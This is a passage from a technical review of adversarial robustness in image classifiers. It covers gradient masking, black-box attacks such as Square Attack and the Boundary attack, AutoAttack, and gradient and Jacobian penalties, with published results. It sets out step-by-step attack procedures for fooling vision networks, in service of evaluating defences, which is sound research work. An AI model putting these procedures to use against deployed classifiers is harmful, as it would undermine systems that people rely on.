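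SPSA can fail when a gradient penalty has flattened the loss around an input. If the flat region extends farther than $h$, both evaluations return the same value and the estimate is zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) warned in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that many robust training methods create a sharp-edged plateau around each image, where neither the gradient nor a numerical estimate of it helps an attacker.

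Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, avoids estimating a gradient at all. Its $\ell_\infty$ version is a random search:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each with a random choice of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in every colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Its area shrinks on a fixed schedule as the attack proceeds.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel.
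4. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

Every candidate lies at a corner of the ball, except in pixels near pure black or white, so a flat patch around the original image has little effect on the search.

The Boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues needs even less information, since it uses only the predicted class. It works from the outside inwards:

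1. Draw random noise images until the network assigns one to a wrong class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image constant.
3. If the network still gives a wrong class, take a small step towards the original, and keep it only if the class stays wrong.
4. Adjust the step lengths so that about half of the sideways steps stay on the wrong side of the boundary, and stop when the inward step has shrunk to almost nothing.

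A saturated or flat loss does not affect this attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its median squared perturbation was about a quarter smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner gradient attack. But this attack minimizes $\ell_2$ distance, so it is less suited to testing claims of $\ell_\infty$ robustness. It is also slow. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image.

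Gradient-free attacks vary widely in strength. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several of them, with 10,000 queries per image and $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 2.5, on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness.

| Attack | Uses gradients? | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 1 start | Yes | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | Yes | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | No | 94.9% |
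| SimBA | No | 75.8% |
| Bandits | No | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | No | 2.4% |

An evaluator who used SignHunter as the gradient-free check would have concluded that PGD was the stronger attack and that the gradients were not masked. SignHunter fails here because it tries only the corners of a small cube inside the $\ell_2$ ball, so it cannot concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels.

A defender can also make score-based attacks fail on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that misdirects these attacks by adding a deterministic bias to what the attacker can observe. Averaging repeated queries removes noise but not this bias. If a model withstands the attacks this way, that is not evidence that its adversarial examples are gone.

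### Transfer from another network

The attacker can also compute adversarial examples on a second network with usable gradients and try them on the target, as Papernot and colleagues did with substitute networks. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a source network as similar to the target as possible and altering the examples until the source misclassifies them with high confidence. They also recommend an adversarially trained source. For a penalized network, the obvious source is the same architecture trained on the same data without the penalty.

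If transferred examples succeed more often than a direct attack, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. If transferred examples fail, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans each image with a trained denoiser before classification. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% against examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

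### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every network:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, against nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it, again for nine target classes.
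- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack does badly in some cases. Across 49 networks, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack did, Square Attack up to 70 points and FAB up to 59, while the gap for APGD with DLR was always less than 12. One CIFAR-10 defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which scrambles the gradients. FAB had no effect on its 79.28% accuracy, the DLR attack reduced it to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together left 18.50%, because different attacks succeed on different images.

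AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test.

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) let a program choose which attacks to combine into an ensemble and how many steps to give each. The resulting ensembles matched or beat existing ones, including AutoAttack, on all but one of 45 leading defences. For 29 of these, they found a lower accuracy than anyone had reported before.

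### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of masked gradients, which Carlini and colleagues built into a longer checklist. Each symptom would be impossible if the attacks were perfect, so seeing one proves that an attack has missed adversarial examples and that the reported accuracy is too high. The network may still be somewhat robust. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack had severely masked gradients, but it kept 40.22% under all of AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at almost the same $\epsilon$.

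When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, it is a symptom of masked gradients, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can and so should win. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two attacks image by image, because similar averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If PGD wins, that is weak evidence that the gradients aren't masked, unless the gradient-free attack was strong and had plenty of queries. Another symptom is a one-step attack that beats PGD, which usually means that PGD is stuck at a local maximum of the loss. A third is that random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.

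**Unbounded attacks leave some accuracy.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative cross-entropy attack at $\epsilon = 255/255$, where the attacker may replace the image completely. This proves the attack was faulty, but it doesn't show how accurate the network would be under a better attack at a small $\epsilon$. A network whose accuracy does fall to chance or below may still have masked gradients, because an attack with a very large $\epsilon$ may escape a flat region that traps it at $8/255$.

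**Accuracy doesn't fall as $\epsilon$ grows.** A larger ball contains the smaller one, so true accuracy under attack cannot rise with $\epsilon$. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed. A level stretch is suspicious but not conclusive, because some networks tolerate perturbations up to a threshold, as when rounding protects MNIST digits.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some completely ineffective defences to pass all of it. Gomes objects that such tests mostly give a yes-or-no result, and proposes metrics for the degree of gradient masking instead.

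### A defence that AutoAttack overstated

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It shows the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which discounts any single layer or class that dominates. Unbounded attacks on it produced pictures that resembled the target class, which seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

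Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defense with the official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at $8/255$. The PGD rows in the table are cumulative.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
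| + examples computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further tuning, including a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a tuned APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Two existing checks would have given a warning. One, a plot of the loss around an image, showed many spikes. The other was a unit test in which the evaluator retrains the network's last layer to guarantee that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time.

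*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of the attack paper by Zhang and colleagues, reported wrong results because the code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. The final images could therefore lie far outside the allowed perturbation ball. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate script.

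Penalized networks have no CrossMax rule and no randomness at test time, so AutoAttack won't necessarily overstate their accuracy by close to 50 points. *Keep It Real* (2025) re-evaluated defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. The accuracy of one collapsed under adaptive attacks, while two that produce more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, even TRADES, an established relative of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. A sound evaluation at one setting therefore doesn't establish a method's robustness at other settings.

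### Adapting the attack to a penalty

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Existing techniques were enough, but no single attack worked on every defence, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

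A penalty acts only during training, so the trained network is an ordinary differentiable one and the attacker has no missing derivatives to replace. The gradients may still not be useful, however. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks. For a gradient or curvature penalty, the account of masking so far suggests changing three parts of PGD.

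The first is the starting point. A gradient penalty flattens the loss at $x$, so the attack should start well away from $x$, near the edge of the ball or at an adversarial example transferred from an unpenalized network. A curvature penalty controls the gradient out to a distance $h$ in the direction it samples, so the attack should also start from points beyond $h$ and from points in other directions. Zhang and colleagues also let the perturbation reach $3\epsilon$ for the first 30% of the steps and $2\epsilon$ for the next 30% before restricting it to $\epsilon$, but in their case accuracy fell by only about one point.

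The attack should use a margin loss, preferably multi-targeted, because a gradient penalty can encourage saturation. Its first steps should be long enough to leave the region that the penalty controls, and later steps should be shorter to refine the result.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the network with the defence removed, to confirm that the attack works. When the defence is a gradient penalty, one can raise its weight gradually from zero. If accuracy under direct attack rises while adversarial examples made on the less penalized networks still fool the more penalized ones, the improvement probably comes from masked gradients.

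### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound, however many attacks fail. A lower bound requires certification, a proof for a given image that no perturbation in the ball changes the predicted class. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST network trained to be certifiable, Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32% at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and AutoAttack left 93.96%. The difference is 64 of the 10,000 test images, which withstood the attack but are not certified.

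Gaps this small are unusual. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that exact verification was often intractable even for modest-sized networks, and that certification mostly worked for networks designed for it. The best uncertified defences often appeared far more robust than any certified ones. Finlay and Oberman's inequality could certify a penalized network only with a proven upper bound on $\omega(\epsilon)$ instead of a sampled estimate. Even a valid certificate covers only the images it was computed for.

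## Penalties on the size of the gradient and the Jacobian

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested first-order penalties mainly on ReLU networks, using attacks that varied widely in strength. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their squared $\ell_2$ penalty on small convolutional networks, using three ten-class datasets: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many fonts) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs).

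### Early tests

In their main experiment, Ross and Doshi-Velez computed FGSM examples on each network and tested them on all the networks. The penalized networks resisted examples from other networks well, and at large $\epsilon$ they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But examples computed on the penalized networks fooled every network, including the penalized ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez conceded that the penalized networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks".

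Direct attacks failed on the masked networks that Papernot and colleagues studied, but transferred examples succeeded. The penalized networks showed the opposite pattern, so they evidently still had gradients that led to adversarial examples. However, their high accuracy on transferred examples is little evidence of the worst loss in the ball, because a perturbation designed for one network may work poorly on another. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen the penalty's strength by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, provided that clean accuracy stayed within 97% of normal, so they tuned the networks for the test on which those networks did best.

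They ran iterative attacks, but didn't use them to measure accuracy. Many of the resulting images resembled the wrong class, so they asked 11 people to label some. On MNIST, people agreed with the attacker's target class for 16.4% of the images made on penalized networks and 2.0% of those made on ordinary ones. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. If an attack has to turn a 3 into something like an 8 before the network misclassifies it, the network may well have learned better features. But the study was small and had no adversarially trained network for comparison, and it doesn't show how many images are still classified correctly under PGD at a fixed $\epsilon$.

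Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used PGD, but only with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. As a check, they repeated their measurements with FGSM, single-step and multi-step $\ell_2$ attacks, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The measured vulnerability differed considerably between attacks, but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm. All these attacks use gradients, so masked gradients would have weakened them all.

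Another of their measurements suggests that the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate even for small perturbations. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 pixels and trained networks against PGD at various strengths. At the test images, the gradient was only about half as large as the average slope of the loss on the way to the adversarial example. The attack changed each pixel by 0.08% of its range, about a fortieth of $8/255$. Small changes add up over more pixels in a large image, so the same discrepancy may appear only at a larger $\epsilon$ on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Still, even training against PGD hadn't made the loss linear over that distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this may be why PGD training works better than one-step training.

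### The finite-difference penalty

Finlay and Oberman wanted to make gradient penalties fast enough for ImageNet and to test them with attacks that gradient masking could not easily defeat. Their penalty uses a finite difference with a step of $h = 0.01$ along the gradient direction $d$. They compute $d$ first and then treat it as a constant, so each update needs only two ordinary backward passes, one to find $d$ and one to update the weights.

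Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $d$ is the gradient's sign vector, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of values in the image. The difference quotient then approximates the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient divided by $\sqrt{N}$. On CIFAR-10 networks, the method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

A Taylor expansion shows what the finite step adds. Where the loss is smooth,

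$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} \;\approx\; \|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2 + \frac{h}{2}\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term is large when the loss curves upwards along the gradient, so the penalty discourages such curvature as well as a steep slope. In a ReLU network, the step can also cross a kink that no derivative at $x$ would reveal. This is how the method restrains the linearization error, though with $h$ this small the curvature term makes little difference unless the curvature is very large.

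### Four attacks and the CIFAR-10 results

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They included the Boundary attack and LogBarrier because neither relies on the gradient at the original image. LogBarrier, which they had developed with a colleague, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original.

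The table gives their $\ell_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10, converted from error rates to accuracy. The adversarially trained networks used seven-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | $\epsilon = 2/255$ | $\epsilon = 8/255$ | Hours to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
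| Adversarial, trained at $2/255$ | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, trained at $8/255$ | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

The penalty does more than flatten the loss at the training images. Accuracy on test images at $8/255$ rises from 1% to 41%, under attacks that include two chosen to get around masking, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier. If the flat regions had been tiny, with the loss just outside them as high as before, one of these two should have brought accuracy back down to nearly zero.

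Finlay and Oberman also call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, though they say adversarial training is better by about 5% at both values of $\epsilon$. At $8/255$, however, the gap is 12.67 percentage points: the penalized network's error is 58.69%, and that of the network adversarially trained at that radius is 46.02%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling 1,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is about 5 points (4.79) only when the penalized network is compared with the one adversarially trained at $2/255$.

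That comparison is no more favourable to the penalty. The network trained at $2/255$ is more accurate than the strongly penalized one on clean images and under attack at both $2/255$ and $8/255$. Its lead at $2/255$ is under two points and could be chance, but on these figures the penalty's only advantage is that training takes half as long. That advantage soon shrank, when Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with one-step attacks. They started the attacks from random points, which avoided the collapse they had seen when starting from the clean image. Croce and Hein measured the network's accuracy at $8/255$ under AutoAttack as 43.21%.

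For $\ell_2$ attacks, Finlay and Oberman report the average size of the smallest successful perturbation. It was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.66 and 0.74 for the adversarially trained networks, and 0.81 for the network with the stronger $\ell_2$ penalty. But the adversarially trained networks were at a disadvantage because they had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the penalized network's clean accuracy had dropped to 79.69%. With the weaker penalty, clean accuracy was 91.97% and the average perturbation size was 0.63, both slightly worse than for the network adversarially trained at $2/255$.

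### Are these gradients masked?

Finlay and Oberman say that their penalty does not cause masking. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, which fits that claim, but one of the other three attacks did so for a significant portion. Finlay and Oberman don't report those three attacks separately, so it is unclear how often the Boundary attack beat PGD. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image in this way. It would also help to know whether other attacks beat PGD more often on the penalized networks than on the adversarially trained ones.

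Their other evidence is the lower bound on accuracy that follows from Proposition 2.2. No attack could break it with the true linearization error $\omega(\epsilon)$, but attacks did break it with their sampled estimate:

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Estimated lower bound | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $2/255$ | 80.60% | 75.08% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | $2/255$ | 79.34% | 81.53% |
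| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | $8/255$ | 44.70% | 41.31% |
| Adversarial, trained at $2/255$ | $2/255$ | 83.98% | 83.20% |
| Adversarial, trained at $8/255$ | $8/255$ | 41.68% | 53.98% |

The violation for the adversarially trained network at $2/255$ is small enough to be sampling error, but the violation of 5.5 points for the weakly penalized network is too large for that. It implies that random sampling missed directions in which the loss rises much faster than the gradient predicts, as would happen if a penalty left steep regions inside the ball. The strongly $\ell_2$-penalized network and the network trained at $8/255$ both have an estimated $\omega$ of 0.02 for $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, but the sampling failure makes this weaker evidence that the two are similar.

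Randomized smoothing provides better evidence. This method classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes a majority vote. If the vote is decisive enough, provably no $\ell_2$ perturbation below a certain size can change its outcome. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed version of the strongly penalized network had a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. Networks that other researchers had trained specifically for smoothing reached 43% and 57%. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's prediction on a single image. But the vote can only be decisive if the network gives the same answer over much of the region around the image, so the penalty must have affected more than the data point itself.

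### ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet using four consumer graphics cards. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training | Clean | $\epsilon = 2/255$ | $\epsilon = 8/255$ | Average $\ell_2$ distance | Hours to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
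| Ordinary | 93.06% | 9.79% | 1.06% | 0.55 | 20.3 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92.34% | 29.44% | 2.47% | 1.14 | 32.6 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 89.74% | 47.21% | 4.07% | 1.75 | 33.9 |

At $2/255$ the improvement is large, though clean accuracy falls by about three points. At $8/255$ almost no accuracy remains. The stronger penalty has a top-5 error of 95.93%, and its top-1 error must be at least as high. The usual $\epsilon$ for ImageNet is $4/255$, which falls between the two columns.

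These networks had an $\ell_2$ penalty, although the attacks were $\ell_\infty$. That mismatch may not matter much, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 after rescaling. The two norms of the gradient were almost proportional in their networks, so reducing one reduced the other. But they tested only much smaller perturbations.

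Finlay and Oberman did not compare their penalty with adversarial training on ImageNet, because they considered adversarial training too slow. Their results therefore show that the penalty can be applied at this scale, but not that it competes with adversarial training. In 2024, gradient penalties did much better on ImageNet, on networks with smooth activations.

### From the loss gradient to the Jacobian

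A penalty on the loss gradient has a loophole that a penalty on the Jacobian closes. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla\ell(x) = J(x)^{\top}(p - y).$$

The loss gradient can shrink because $J$ shrinks, which makes the logits less sensitive to the input, or because $p$ approaches $y$, as in a saturated network.

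Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the others. Multiplying all its logits by 2.6 raises this probability to 99.99% without moving the decision boundary. Each entry of $p - y$ becomes 1,000 times smaller and each entry of $J$ becomes 2.6 times larger, so the loss gradient falls by a factor of about 385. A penalty on the squared loss gradient therefore falls by a factor of almost 150,000, whereas a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm rises by a factor of nearly 7.

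Simon-Gabriel and colleagues considered the same weighting sensible. They showed that the squared loss gradient is a sum over pairs of classes, with each term multiplied by the probabilities of the two classes. The penalty therefore concentrates on images near the decision boundary, where it seems to be needed. This is reasonable if confidently classified images are far from the boundary, but a network with large logits can be confident about images right next to it.

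The Jacobian penalty has the opposite loophole, since shrinking the logits reduces it, again without moving the decision boundary. Dividing all the logits by 10 makes the squared Jacobian norm 100 times smaller. The cross-entropy loss partly counteracts this, because smaller logits mean less confident predictions. Robustness depends on the size of the Jacobian relative to the correct logit's lead over the others.

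Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, make this explicit. If the logits were linear, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be the correct logit's lead over $k$ divided by the length of the lead's gradient. That length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F$. To first order, the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the prediction therefore satisfies

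$$d^* \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k \ne y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\;\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

Rescaling the logits changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so neither loophole improves the bound. But the bound is still first-order. The effect of a finite perturbation depends on the Jacobian along the whole line from the original image to the perturbed one, and the penalty acts only at the training image.

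### Tests of Jacobian penalties

To check how far the flattening extends, Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Jacobian norm on MNIST at the original images and at adversarial examples found by DeepFool. The norms were 0.14 and 0.188 in an ordinary network, and 0.032 and 0.055 in a network trained with the penalty. The penalty thus reduced the norm by a factor of 4.4 at the original images and 3.4 at the adversarial examples. Most of the reduction extended to the adversarial examples, at least on MNIST and at points that a gradient attack can find.

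The distance to those adversarial examples increased much less, from 20.7% to 34.2% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, a factor of about 1.7. If the leads had stayed the same, the bound would have grown by a factor of 4.4. The bound can be loose, but smaller logits probably account for part of the fall in the Jacobian norm.

On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained each network normally and then continued training with the penalty. They compared it with several alternatives, including the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalizes the difference between the logits' gradients for every pair of classes.

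| Training | Clean accuracy | DeepFool distance, as % of image length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly triples the distance and slightly improves clean accuracy. Jakubovitz and Giryes concluded that it generally works better than adversarial training. But they used the early form of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, which hardly changed the distance. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, PGD training multiplied the average $\ell_2$ distance by more than five. The networks and attacks differ, so the factors aren't strictly comparable, but Jakubovitz and Giryes evidently compared the Jacobian penalty with a weak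 form of adversarial training.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also used FGSM and an attack that changes one pixel at a time. The Jacobian penalty did best under FGSM on both datasets, while the loss-gradient penalty did better under the second attack on MNIST. They used neither PGD nor any gradient-free attack. Like other gradient attacks, DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary if it follows a poor path there.

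It's also hard to rank the penalties from these results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that at high strengths the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than penalties on the loss gradient, but it does better in the table above. The loss-gradient penalty in the table may have been too weak, since it left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Computing the exact Jacobian norm takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* describes a cheaper way. For a random unit vector $v$ with one entry for each of the $C$ classes,

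$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = C \; \mathbb{E}_v\big[\,\|v^{\top}J(x)\|_2^2\,\big].$$

The vector $v^{\top}J$ is the input gradient of a single number, the weighted sum of logits $v \cdot f(x)$, so one backward pass computes it. One random vector per image gives a noisy estimate, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images. On MNIST, training with one vector gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty, and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, it took about twice as long as ordinary training.

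The penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. Weight decay alone reduced it to 4.6, but ordinary networks trained with weight decay still have almost no robustness to PGD. A large reduction in the norm is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the network is also tested with an attack. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* also shows two-dimensional slices through a test image, in which the penalty moves the decision boundary outwards. However, the slices have random directions, and a random slice in 784 dimensions is likely to miss an adversarial direction.

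### Training the gradient to look like an image

The loss gradient has one value for every value in the image, so one can display it as a picture. For ordinary networks the picture looks like noise, but for adversarially trained networks it often shows the object's outlines. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would, conversely, make it robust.

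Chan and colleagues' method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. In JARN, the classifier computes its loss gradient for a training image (which Chan and colleagues call the Jacobian), and a small adaptor layer converts the gradient to the value range of an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these converted gradients from real images, while the classifier learns both to classify correctly and to fool the discriminator. The classifier also trains on images with uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon$ added to each pixel.

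The theoretical case for JARN is thin. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that relates the distance to the boundary, estimated to first order, to the alignment between the image and the gradient $g$ of the lead:

$$\text{estimated distance} \;\le\; \text{alignment} + \frac{\text{constant}}{\|g\|}.$$

The theorem gives an upper bound on the estimated distance, so a network with poor alignment and a large gradient cannot have a large estimated distance. Good alignment raises the bound, but the theorem doesn't rule out a perfectly aligned network with a boundary right next to every image.

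Chan and colleagues tested JARN on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ and compared it with other methods, including double backpropagation.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
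| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

Under FGSM, JARN looks more robust than PGD training. With longer attacks, the accuracy of the PGD-trained network levels off, but JARN's keeps falling and nearly halves between 10 and 20 steps. Because it is still dropping this fast, JARN's accuracy under the longest attack is only a loose upper bound on its robustness. Random noise accounts for much of JARN's result. Noise alone, without any training on gradients, gives the same accuracy as JARN under FGSM and about half of JARN's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

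The double-backpropagation row seems to contradict Finlay and Oberman, whose gradient penalty kept 41% at the same $\epsilon$. The difference is probably due to the penalty's strength, since their network lost almost five points of clean accuracy, whereas the double-backpropagation network gained slightly over ordinary training. The row is therefore a reason for caution about weak penalties under one-step attacks, but it is little evidence about strong penalties.

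To rule out masking, Chan and colleagues tested JARN on adversarial examples computed on other networks. Its accuracy was 76.7% on examples from a PGD-trained network and 17.4% on examples from a second JARN network. They concluded that JARN does not rely on masking, because both figures are higher than its 15.5% accuracy under direct attack. But an attacker with full access to the network should do much better than one who works on a copy with different weights, so the small gap between 17.4% and 15.5% suggests that the direct attack was weak.

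Croce and Hein confirmed this when they ran AutoAttack on JARN:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 93.79% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 2.06% |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 0.53% |
| FAB | 58.13% |
| Square Attack | 71.43% |
| All four | 0.26% |

The attack with the cross-entropy loss is close to the original PGD attack, but it uses 100 steps and adjusts their size. These changes alone reduced accuracy from 15.5% to 2.06%. JARN's gradients therefore did lead to adversarial examples when the attack took enough steps of a suitable size. The gradient-free Square Attack was far less effective than PGD, so an evaluator who relied on it to detect gradient masking would have found nothing wrong. Doubling the number of PGD steps was more informative here, and the original results already showed accuracy falling with each doubling.

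JARN classified 26 of the 10,000 test images correctly under all four attacks. Its gradients nevertheless resemble the training images, much as those of PGD-trained networks do. Ross and Doshi-Velez had suggested that readable gradients and robustness go together, and they often do in adversarially trained networks, where readable gradients are a by-product of resisting attacks. JARN was trained directly for readable gradients and produced them, but with almost no robustness.

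A small gradient norm is some evidence of robustness in a PGD-trained network, because PGD training does not explicitly target the norm. In a network trained with a gradient penalty, it mainly shows that the optimizer reduced the penalty.

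## Gradient penalties on networks with smooth activations

Finlay and Oberman's penalized ResNet-50 kept 47.21% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 2/255$. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a network with a gradient penalty and no perturbed images. It kept 66.20% top-1 accuracy at the same $\epsilon$. They attribute most of the difference to the network's activation functions, which are smooth where ReLU has a kink.

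### The penalty and the ImageNet results

Their training objective is

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\,\ell(x) + \lambda_{\text{GN}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1, \qquad \lambda_{\text{CE}} = 0.8,\;\; \lambda_{\text{GN}} = 1.2,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$. The constant $\sigma = 0.225$ is the standard deviation used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the attacker's budget in the rescaled units. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order formula for the worst loss in an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty counts 1.5 times as much as in that formula. To first order, the network therefore trains for a ball of radius $6/255$, although the tests use $4/255$. The penalty is exact, computed by double backpropagation and not by finite differences.

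Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a base-size Swin Transformer (Swin-B), which divides an image into patches and computes how neighbouring patches should influence each other. They started with weights from ordinary training on ImageNet, then trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, raising the penalty to full strength over the first five. For comparison, they used a leading recipe for adversarial training with three-step PGD, also starting with weights from ordinary training.

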